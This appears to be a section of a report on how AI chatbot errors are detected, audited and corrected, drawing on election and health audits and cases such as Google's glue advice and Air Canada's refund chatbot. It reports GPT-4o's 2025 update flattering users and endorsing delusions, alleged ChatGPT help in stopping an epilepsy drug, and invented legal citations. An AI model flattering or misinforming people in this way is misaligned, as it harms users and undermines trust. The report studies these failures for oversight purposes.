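The researchers then showed such responses to 300 paid online participants, who spoke English, German or Chinese. Participants rated how accurate each false statement was, read a model's response to it, and rated the statement again. They also had to pick search terms from the response, so that they read it for a purpose, as a student would. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 47% of the time after reading a plain correction, and 29% of the time after reading only a hint that it was wrong. The German results were almost the same, and in both groups only plain corrections reliably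 changed participants' minds. Among Chinese speakers, the only effective responses were those that started with agreement and then hinted at the error.

Even a plain correction left more than half of the English speakers' ratings wrong or undecided. The statements were difficult and the participants had no personal stake in them, so a patient reading about his own tablets might well pay more attention. But attention would help him only if the response corrected his mistake, and a third of these responses contained no correction.

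### Asking a second model

A careful user could put the question to another company's chatbot, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong about methotrexate 5% of the time, and their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on language puzzles, both will be wrong 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent errors. When the first chatbot is wrong, the second would then repeat the error 42% of the time and reveal it the other 58%. If the correlation is similar for medical facts, a second chatbot would reveal a larger share of errors than people caught by their own judgment in the experiments above, and Magnus is too dismissive of sampling.

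However, agreement between two chatbots is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine systems, including search engines, language models and AI summaries, on yes-or-no questions from real search logs. All three kinds of system did better when the true answer was yes. The answer to "Can I take methotrexate every day?" is no, so a chatbot and a search engine may both be more likely than usual to mislead a patient who asks it.

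A false assumption in the user's question can also mislead both chatbots if he pastes the same question into each. *Pushback in a Haystack* suggests he would do better to copy out the claim and ask whether it is true. But a user who doesn't doubt the first answer has no reason to check it either way.

### Noticing without reporting

Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they replied to, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or proposing a correction. Nobody checked whether those answers were wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often users notice errors. It also leaves out people who read an answer and closed the window, and checks that people made elsewhere and never mentioned. Objecting to an answer in the chat is different from reporting it to someone who can fix the system.

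The objections were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed over 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted writing help, perhaps because people notice errors when code doesn't run. Users made all of these objections to the chatbot rather than to the company behind it.

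None of the user experiments described here measured whether people reported the errors they noticed, and reporting isn't among the outcomes listed for the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. The detection rate depends on both noticing and reporting, so any estimate of it is very uncertain. If users notice 40% of wrong answers and one in 20 of those who notice sends a report, the detection rate is 2%. If only one in 1,000 does, the rate is 0.04%, and a systematic error would mislead 2,500 people on average before the first report. To narrow this range, providers could use their own records to count how many users who correct the chatbot also press the feedback button.

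## Audits of search engines and AI answers

Researchers outside the AI companies can't read other people's chats, but they can ask the same systems their own questions. In such an audit, a small team compares hundreds or thousands of answers and can find contradictions that no single user would see.

### How an audit works

Auditors have to choose the questions, accounts, locations, number of repeats and scoring rule, and each choice affects the result. One example is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study of AI advice on US elections by De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and put them to six companies' models in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of each state's questions were things a voter might ask, such as whether she can vote by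 mail, and the other five contained false or misleading claims.

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language. Each session was new, with no earlier chats, was located in the relevant state, and had web search turned on. Before scoring, the researchers used official sources to write a full correct answer to every voter question. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with this key and pointed out possible mistakes, and seven analysts then scored the answers by hand.

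This is a scripted audit, because the researchers decide what to ask. Researchers can also ask users to donate data, for instance by installing a browser extension or handing over their chats, as some of the people in Biswas and Lin's study agreed to do. Donated chats show what people really asked and what a personalized system told them. But volunteers may not be typical users, and nobody has prepared correct answers to their questions.

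A provider can also give researchers access to its records. For AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of three German state elections in September 2024, Microsoft supplied some usage data for its Copilot chatbot. The data contained a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections, from the four days around each one. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were deciding how to vote or looking for the results, and they had little chance to ask for better data.

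### From personalized search to varying answers

Researchers were auditing web search long before chatbots became popular. Many people worried that personalized algorithms would narrow what each person sees, an effect Eli Pariser called the filter bubble in 2011. Search audits by Hannák and colleagues in 2013 and Robertson and colleagues in 2018 found less personalization than many had feared.

Personalization is hard to measure because search results also change with the time, the location and the computers that handle the request. Two people may therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to their histories. An auditor needs a control, such as two identical new accounts that send the same query at the same moment. Only differences larger than those between the two accounts' results can count as personalization.

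AI answers differ a lot even when the requests are identical. The largest measurement of this is *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), which used 200 questions that call for a list, such as requests for products, treatments or warning signs. The researchers sent each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times per system from Germany and 50 from the United States. They collected 60,000 responses between 11 and 14 July 2026, without logging in.

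Two answers to the same request named different first items 32% of the time. In 74% of the 1,200 combinations of question, engine and country, the first item changed at least once in the 50 runs. The lists also varied in which items they included. The researchers divided the number of items two lists shared by the number of distinct items across both and got 0.60 on average, the same score as two eight-item lists with six items in common.

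Some of this variation is harmless, since a list of good board games can start with any of dozens of games. Lists for objective questions agreed more than lists for subjective ones. When two answers put different items first, both items appeared in both lists about four times in ten. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured only whether answers agreed, so a stable answer in their data may be wrong, even though an unstable one may list several good options.

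Still, the result makes users less likely to catch errors by comparing answers. If answers often differ for trivial reasons, people will probably learn to ignore the differences, including those that point to an error.

Switching to another engine changed the answers more than asking the same one again. To measure this, the researchers used the same kind of control as in a personalization study:

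P = ½(s₁₁ + s₂₂) − s₁₂

Here s₁₁ is the average similarity between two runs of the first engine, s₂₂ is the same average for the second engine, and s₁₂ is the similarity between a run of one and a run of the other. If P is zero, switching engines makes no more difference than asking the same engine again. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Two runs of one engine had an average similarity of 0.69, and P averaged 0.18, so answers from two different engines had an average similarity of about 0.51. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in all their answers, while Perplexity never listed it.

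The stability of the answers depended mostly on the individual question. Topic, engine and country together explained less than 5% of the variation in stability, so an auditor can't assume, for example, that all health questions get stable answers. Questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, one of which consists of real chats. Audits that use only researchers' own questions may therefore make chatbots look more stable than they are for ordinary users.

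### Different sources, different answers

An AI system that searches the web can vary in which pages it finds and what it writes about them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tried to separate these two kinds of variation in Reddit Answers, a feature that writes replies from discussions on the forum site Reddit. They took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities and asked Reddit Answers each question three times, about five hours apart.

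For questions from large communities, 42% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts. When they did, the two answers were nearly identical 90% of the time. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation comes from the search. They are probably right, although Reddit would produce the same pattern if it sometimes stored a finished answer and reused it. For questions from smaller communities, only 25% of pairs used the same posts, so people with more unusual problems got less consistent answers.

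The finding doesn't hold for the general chatbots. In *Ask Again*, ChatGPT's lists differed even when it sent the same search query and cited the same websites, and shared sources explained little of the variation on any engine. An auditor can therefore often trace a wrong answer on Reddit to particular posts, but on ChatGPT the cited sources are a weaker clue to where an error came from.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 websites that each system cited most in response to 11,000 questions people had typed into Google. Google's AI summaries shared 68% of their top sites with Google's ordinary results, but a GPT model with web search shared only about a quarter with either. The GPT model cited Wikipedia in 49% of its answers and almost never cited social media.

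Wikipedia's editors indirectly check some of what chatbot users read. If an editor corrects a sentence, a chatbot that later looks up the article can use the corrected version, though its user won't see the edit history or the discussion page.

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's summaries. The first two figures are the more informative comparison because they come from the same model. Google's summaries come from a different company's model, so search may not explain the whole drop to 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old by now. Using fewer tentative words is justified if searching makes answers more accurate, but it gives readers one less reason to check an answer that is wrong.

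### The website and the programming interface

Auditors often send their questions through an API, a connection that lets a program use a model directly. This is much faster than typing them into a website, but ordinary users go through the website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias to ChatGPT's website and to the API version of the same model, three times each, with and without web search. Without search, the website's accuracy was two to three percentage points lower than the API's. With search, the website was more accurate on one of the two question sets and less accurate on the other. Searching lowered accuracy in both versions and on both question sets, by up to eight points, perhaps because many of the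 questions call for judgment rather than facts from the web.

The sources differed much more. Of all the pages that either version cited for a question, only 4% appeared in both. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, but an audit through the API can't show which pages a website user would see.

On sensitive topics, a model's API and its chatbot can give completely different results. AlgorithmWatch got inaccurate answers from Google's Gemini in 45% to 60% of cases through the API. In the Gemini chatbot, a filter blocked nearly all election questions, so most users would never have seen those errors. Reporting only the API figure would have badly misjudged the risk, at least for voters who used the chatbot.

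De la Fuente and colleagues used the API for five of the six models they tested. Based on the ChatGPT comparison, the accuracy rates they found may be close to what voters would have got on the companies' websites, unless the companies had added election filters there.

### Wrong answers about voting

In that study, 71% of the English answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter could need, and 12% contained outdated or false information. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% contained outdated or false information. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

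Several models made the same mistakes. In Arizona, officials contact voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't seem to match, and the voter then has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election, an earlier rule, but in 2026 it was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday, 3 November, so a voter who believed the chatbot would have thought the deadline was 10 November instead of 8 November. All six models also said in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot if the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025.

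These systematic errors recur across companies as well as users, so a voter who checked one chatbot against another could easily have got the same wrong answer from both.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose these states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country. The models did better with false claims, rejecting 91% of those in the English questions and endorsing about 1%. But most of these claims were well known, and fact-checkers had already written about many of them.

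Other audits of election answers reached very different results. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none of 402 answers early in 2026. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of four chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterm elections were flawed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives a separate figure for factual errors in the Forum AI study.

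| Audit | What counted against an answer | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | A factual error | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or false information | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated, false or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A factual error, partisan lean or poor choice of source | 90% |

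These figures don't contradict each other, because the auditors asked different systems different questions and counted different things. For the same reason, none of them is an error rate for chatbots in general. The 0% is also less impressive than it looks, because during the second round Google began replacing many of its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which leave hardly any text that could be wrong. ChatGPT's written answers had no factual errors either, but 89% of those about candidates for governor left out some of the candidates.

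### Asking every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on a team that asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 1,540 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team scored the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and what it calls civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information.

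Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring mistakes were presenting outdated figures or policies as current and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as applying throughout it. For example, a chatbot could give a tenant in Scotland an accurate account of English tenancy law, which does not apply there.

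Asking the same question every day can catch an error that comes and goes, but it doesn't explain why the error does so. Asking it again within a few minutes helps to separate chance from a changed model or a different web page. In a four-day study, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers a few minutes apart differed as much as answers further apart, so much of the apparent day-to-day change may be chance.

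Health audits have found similar problems. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), researchers rated half of the answers five chatbots gave to medical questions as somewhat or highly problematic. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" when researchers asked them about 30 recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR also put the questions to search engines. Most audits lack this comparison, so they can't show whether people would have been better informed without a chatbot.

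### What scripted questions miss

All of these audits measure how a chatbot answers one clear question from a user it has no stored information about. For many users, however, the system has stored facts about them or their earlier chats. Encarnación and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that found differences between answers from the API and answers given to logged-in users, but the study covered only 13 questions.

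States United tried to test personalization with a Google account that had browsed sites casting doubt on elections. All 79 of the account's responses came after Google had switched to showing only links, so the researchers had no written answers to compare. A product change like this can ruin an outside experiment even if the company doesn't know the experiment is happening.

Scripted audits also miss the effects of conversation. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better on their own than people did when using them. A scripted audit would have measured the models' own performance correctly, but that score would have been a very poor guide to how their users did. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly call their own results on false claims a best case, because a user who argues back over several turns may get the chatbot to agree.

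Even a small change in the question can hide an error. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a ballot without them could still count. Because voters are more likely to ask a broad question, an auditor who asked only the direct one would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots described the rule correctly to most voters.

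Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a model gives the wrong methotrexate schedule 4% of the time, an auditor who asks 50 times still has a 13% chance of never seeing the error. ODI, a British research institute, found that models answering questions about government services were generally accurate but had a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong. Auditors need to repeat questions many times to measure how often such answers occur.

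Repeating questions means asking fewer different ones, though. An auditor collecting 2,400 answers can ask 2,400 questions once or 48 questions 50 times each. Asking many different questions once gives a better estimate of the average error rate. But it can't show whether a particular wrong answer was a one-off or is reaching thousands of other people, unless the same mistake turns up in other models or languages, as it did for Arizona and Pennsylvania.

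### Can an audit replace many readers?

For common questions with known answers, an audit can catch errors sooner than readers can. An auditor who knows the correct answer can find a systematic error on the first try, perhaps before any voter has asked the question. Without an audit, the error might mislead thousands of people before one of them reports it.

Audits can only cover questions that an auditor thinks to ask. An auditor in 2005 would probably not have thought to check the false claim about John Seigenthaler that his friend happened to find on Wikipedia. Readers bring their own questions and knowledge to a shared text, so they check things that nobody planned to check.

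Making an audit larger helps only up to a point. AlgorithmWatch collected 598,717 answers to 817 questions about three German elections, too many for people to read. The errors varied so much between models and topics that the researchers found no single method for detecting them that worked at this scale. But mistakes often recurred, and recurring mistakes are the ones an audit can find and a provider can usefully fix.

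Audits work best as a substitute for readers who catch errors when the stakes are high and the questions are predictable, as with voting deadlines or the doses of common drugs. For an unusual combination of drugs or an obscure local rule, they offer about as little protection as the few readers of a rarely visited Wikipedia page. An audit also can't help someone who has already received a one-off wrong answer, because the auditor never learns about it.

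### Whether published findings lead to repair

AlgorithmWatch tested whether companies fix the errors that audits find. It sent them its findings about the two state elections on 1 September 2024, then checked the answers again before a third election on 22 September. Only Microsoft's answers changed. Copilot went from blocking about 35% of election questions in August to blocking about 80%. The error rates of the two OpenAI models stayed at about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o.

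Blocking questions is a crude fix because it removes right answers along with wrong ones, and AlgorithmWatch estimated that only 5% to 10% of Copilot's answers had contained clear factual errors. The block was also uneven, stopping most questions about how to vote but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates, whom an invented scandal could seriously harm.

Providers may also fix the reported examples without fixing the cause. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes how Amazon's voice assistant had presented false claims as the findings of the fact-checkers who had debunked them. Amazon acknowledged the errors and appeared to stop them. The charity then tried other questions and got five more such answers, this time credited to the Australian Associated Press. One was that the US Food and Drug Administration had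 said there was no evidence that the mpox virus exists.

Repeated news audits show little sign that AI assistants are improving quickly. In December 2024, BBC journalists asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news and found significant issues in 51% of the answers (The Decoder, *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*). The European Broadcasting Union coordinated a follow-up, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants. Almost half of the answers had a significant issue and 20% had major factual errors, according to DW, one of the broadcasters. The questions and languages were different, so the assistants may have improved somewhat, but they can't have improved dramatically.

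States United found that the share of answers with errors fell from about 7% or 8% to none within a few months. Nothing suggests that its findings caused the drop. The companies may have released better models, and the second round covered three states instead of six.

An auditor could learn more by reporting a randomly chosen half of the errors it finds and checking later whether those disappear faster than the rest. Leaving a wrong voting deadline unreported would be hard to defend, but the method would be reasonable for harmless errors.

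People other than the provider can also fix some errors by correcting the sources behind them. De la Fuente and colleagues traced many of the errors they found to particular sources, and they advise election officials to remove old pages and outdated documents from their websites. Correcting one official page could improve several chatbots' answers at once, which would be useful for errors that most of the models shared, such as the Arizona deadline. The researchers also ask AI companies for clearer ways to report errors.

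Correcting the public record doesn't always fix chatbots' answers, however. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. Several models still gave misinformation when a correction was already online.

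## How known AI errors came to light

Several of the best-known AI errors came to light because a user posted a screenshot or an opponent in a dispute looked something up, not because an audit found them. For six cases from the past few years, we can trace who noticed the error, how it became public, how long that took, and whom the correction helped.

| Case | Who noticed | How it became public | Time taken | Repair |
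|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's glue and rocks answers, 2024 | People using Google | Screenshots on social media | About two weeks from launch to Google's account of its fixes | System changes for later searches |
| Google's liver-test summaries, 2026 | Journalists and medical experts | Newspaper investigation | Unknown | No summary for the reported searches |
| Over-agreeable ChatGPT, 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff | Posts online | Five days from first release to withdrawal | Earlier version for all users |
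| Grok's off-topic replies, 2025 | Users of X | The replies were already public | About a day | Corrected instructions for all users |
| Air Canada's refund advice, 2022 | One customer | Tribunal decision | 15 months | C$812.02 for that customer |
| Invented case in a prosecution file, 2026 | The boy's lawyers | High Court judgment | Six months | None, as the outcome stood |

### Errors that made people laugh

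In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon posted many screenshots of bad ones on social media. Fortune (2024) quotes the most famous, which recommended stirring an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce so that the cheese wouldn't slide off. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed another, a recommendation to eat one to three rocks a day. That idea came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a geological software company had republished the joke online, and hardly any other page dealt with the question.

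An AI Overview is closer to a shared text than a chat is, because anyone who sees a screenshot of one can run the same search and may well get a similar answer. Google recommended this check and said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. But the check is conclusive only if the bad answer appears again. If it doesn't, the screenshot may be fake, Google may have fixed the problem, or the answer may have varied.

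People shared the glue answer because it was so obviously wrong that it was funny. Screenshots therefore tend to expose errors that were unlikely to fool many people.

In January 2026, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* on a *Guardian* investigation into Google's health answers. People who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests were given numbers that ignored age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Experts called this "dangerous" because someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the numbers and conclude that they were healthy. Patients can't easily notice what such a summary leaves out. This omission came to light because journalists suspected a problem and experts knew what should have been there. Nobody outside Google can tell how many patients had relied on the numbers by then.

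### Errors that people liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Many users reported that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025).

OpenAI's own tests missed the model's sycophancy before its release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI now believes that several training changes combined to cause the problem, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

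Feedback from individual users has a serious weakness because it measures how satisfied they were, and a satisfied user may be badly informed. Someone who gets praise for a bad plan has little reason to press thumbs-down and may well press thumbs-up. If the provider then trains the model on these ratings, it can make the error more common.

A single flattering reply could pass for ordinary politeness. Once users posted their chats, others could see that people with very different plans were getting the same enthusiasm. OpenAI also monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. A provider that looks at many private answers together can therefore find a systematic error within days.

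Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions in public on the social network X. Anyone can tag it under a post, and everyone who reads the thread sees the same reply. In May 2025 it started answering unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours and could link to the replies instead of relying on screenshots. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions.

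Like any shared text, a public reply also spreads its errors until somebody objects. The replies of May 2025 were easy to catch because they were so far off topic that readers could see something was wrong without knowing anything about South Africa.

### Errors that an opponent had reason to find

On the day their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes Moffatt's screenshot of the reply, which told customers who had already traveled that they could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week. But another page on the website, which the chatbot had linked to in its reply, explained that the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

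Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot in February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the refund, and a year later the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered it to. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its site, saying that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.

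The error was easy to prove because a screenshot preserved the chatbot's answer and the airline's public policy page contradicted it. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had to rely on memory or on the airline to produce its own copy of the chat.

Lawyers have stronger reasons than airline customers to check the other side's claims. They are paid partly to find mistakes, and they can look up cited cases in public collections of judgments. This is probably why invented citations are the best-documented kind of AI error. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about them. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts his count at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, says most involve people representing themselves.

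The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in the first eight weeks or so of the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200, although cases that take time to reach the database could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

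That is reasonable if he means invented citations. But Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent has no reason to complain about a weak argument and may welcome it. As models invent fewer cases, more of the remaining errors will be ones the other side can't spot or doesn't want to report.

In a recent English case, an error that had gone uncorrected inside the prosecution service was found once defence lawyers could read the document. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had charged a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April 2026 to continue the case, and her written record referred three times to a 2024 judgment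 called *R v J*. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The error had been in the record for 169 days when the CPS disclosed it to the boy's lawyers on 7 October. They found that *R v J* didn't exist, and by 15 October the first prosecutor had signed a statement explaining the mistake.

The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had drawn from *R v J* weren't in that case either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the court rejected her criticisms of the others. An invented source can be attached to a correct statement, so a false citation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

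The judgment doesn't mention AI. The *Guardian* understands that *R v J* came from an AI summary in an internet search, but the CPS has said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. Because the judgment doesn't reproduce the search result, outsiders can't tell whether other lawyers got the same case.

The side that cites a nonexistent case is sometimes the first to notice the error. In one extradition case, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two nonexistent judgments and told the court that the other side had pointed them out. Law Society Gazette reports that this was wrong, because a junior barrister working for the CPS had failed to find the cases and raised the matter shortly before. The CPS had to apologize a second time. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* adds that the court already had the false citations when it was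 deciding whether to allow the appeal, and nobody identified them then.

### Errors that never became public

The table includes only errors that became public, so it can't show how often private errors come to light. It would look much the same whether the public heard about half of them or one in a million. It also leaves out errors that users reported and providers quietly fixed, so private correction may work better than these cases suggest.

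Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has the same limitation. He says it covers court decisions, not all fake citations. A case is included only if somebody notices the fake citation, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. The true number of affected cases would be about 4,700 if half of them reach the database, and about 47,000 if one in 20 does.

English counts differ for similar reasons. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Many lower courts don't publish their decisions, so both counts probably miss cases in which people are least likely to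 have a lawyer.

Errors in health advice are even harder to count, because a patient has no opponent who reads the advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their claim that she reduced her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero with ChatGPT's help, and that this contributed to her death. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the advice became public only after she died, because her family sued.

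The details of each case are better evidence than the list as a whole. The invented judgment went undetected for months until the opposing lawyers got the file, and the liver-test numbers became news only after experts examined them. But publicity often came after detection. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake in a private email a year before the tribunal's decision, and the barrister in the extradition case found the problem by trying to look up the citations. The most important factor seems to have been that the answer reached someone with a reason to check it and a reliable source to check it against. That can be a journalist, an opponent, a colleague or sometimes the person who asked the question.

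### One repair for every user

AI providers have an advantage over people who correct pages, because one company controls the system that writes all the answers. On the night of Sunday, 27 April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. No encyclopedia could reach that many people with a correction in a day, and people who edit pages have to find every copy of an error separately. Wikipedia's citations to retracted papers, for example, often stay unrepaired for years.

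A central repair can also correct answers to questions nobody has asked yet. After the glue and rocks answers, Google made more than a dozen changes to its system. It limited the use of satire and forum posts that could mislead people, and it stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search where they weren't helpful. If these changes worked as intended, they prevented many errors that no user had reported.

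OpenAI's repair was unusually easy, however, because the fault came from a single update a few days earlier and the company still had the previous version. If a model learned the wrong dosing schedule for methotrexate in its original training, its developer has no correct version to restore. A company with central control of a model can also spread mistakes as efficiently as repairs. The faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI hadn't announced it because the company expected the change to be subtle.

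### What a patch leaves behind

Some fixes cover little more than the reported example. After the *Guardian*'s investigation, Google removed its AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar search about liver function tests. Two days after the removal became news, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search produced an AI Overview. But slightly reworded versions could still trigger one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

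A narrow patch can look complete because people checking it are likely to start with the wording in the news report. Patients word their questions in many ways. If the two searches whose summaries were removed made up a fifth of all searches about normal liver results, the other four fifths could still have produced a summary. Not all of those summaries would have repeated the error, but nobody had shown that they were right. Removing a summary leaves patients with ordinary search results, but it doesn't supply the missing information about age and sex.

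Google's broader repairs in 2024 also had gaps. About two weeks after Google described them, *Fortune* reported that the glue advice "remains strong". Alexa similarly kept giving false answers after Amazon's fix.

### The people who already had the answer

Fixing an AI system protects people who ask later, but someone who already received a wrong answer and never follows technology news could easily still believe it. Neither Google's account of its 2024 errors nor OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's flattery mentions notifying users who had already received bad answers. The tribunal's order against Air Canada covers only Moffatt, although other customers may have asked the chatbot the same thing and paid the full fare.

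There can be many such people even when the repair is quick. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million users asked for personal advice during those few days, five million people may have received encouragement that OpenAI later judged unsafe to leave in place.

Wikipedia can't notify people who read an error before it was fixed, since it doesn't know who most of them are. Chatbot providers often do know. Many users have accounts with a saved chat history, so the company could put a correction in the conversation where the error appeared. Carmakers do something similar when they write to the owners of cars with faulty brakes.

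Correction notices would be harder to write for some errors than for others. Flattery is spread over a whole conversation, so there is no particular sentence to withdraw. A wrong dose is easier to identify, but the provider would still have to find the users who received it. If a chatbot wrongly told 400 of 10,000 patients to take methotrexate daily, a notice to all 10,000 would needlessly worry 9,600 of them, and users who get too many such notices may stop reading them. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a mistake that can kill, but plainly not for a wrong film date.

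The CPS, a user of AI rather than a provider, made the most thorough search for earlier victims in these cases. Legal Futures reports that after the extradition case, senior CPS managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. They could review them because the CPS had kept its files and knew who had written them.

### Repairs that outsiders cannot inspect

Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the *Guardian* it doesn't comment on individual removals. Outsiders can see that a summary has disappeared, but not how many other searches the change affected or why Google chose those searches. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a drug dose in an article, anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

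In 2024 Google reported that AI Overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries where they appeared. Outsiders can't check this figure, and it is a poor measure of accuracy because Google was counting harmful or obscene content rather than wrong answers.

OpenAI was much more open about GPT-4o. It described its training changes, admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Other developers can learn from that account, but they can't independently check OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong.

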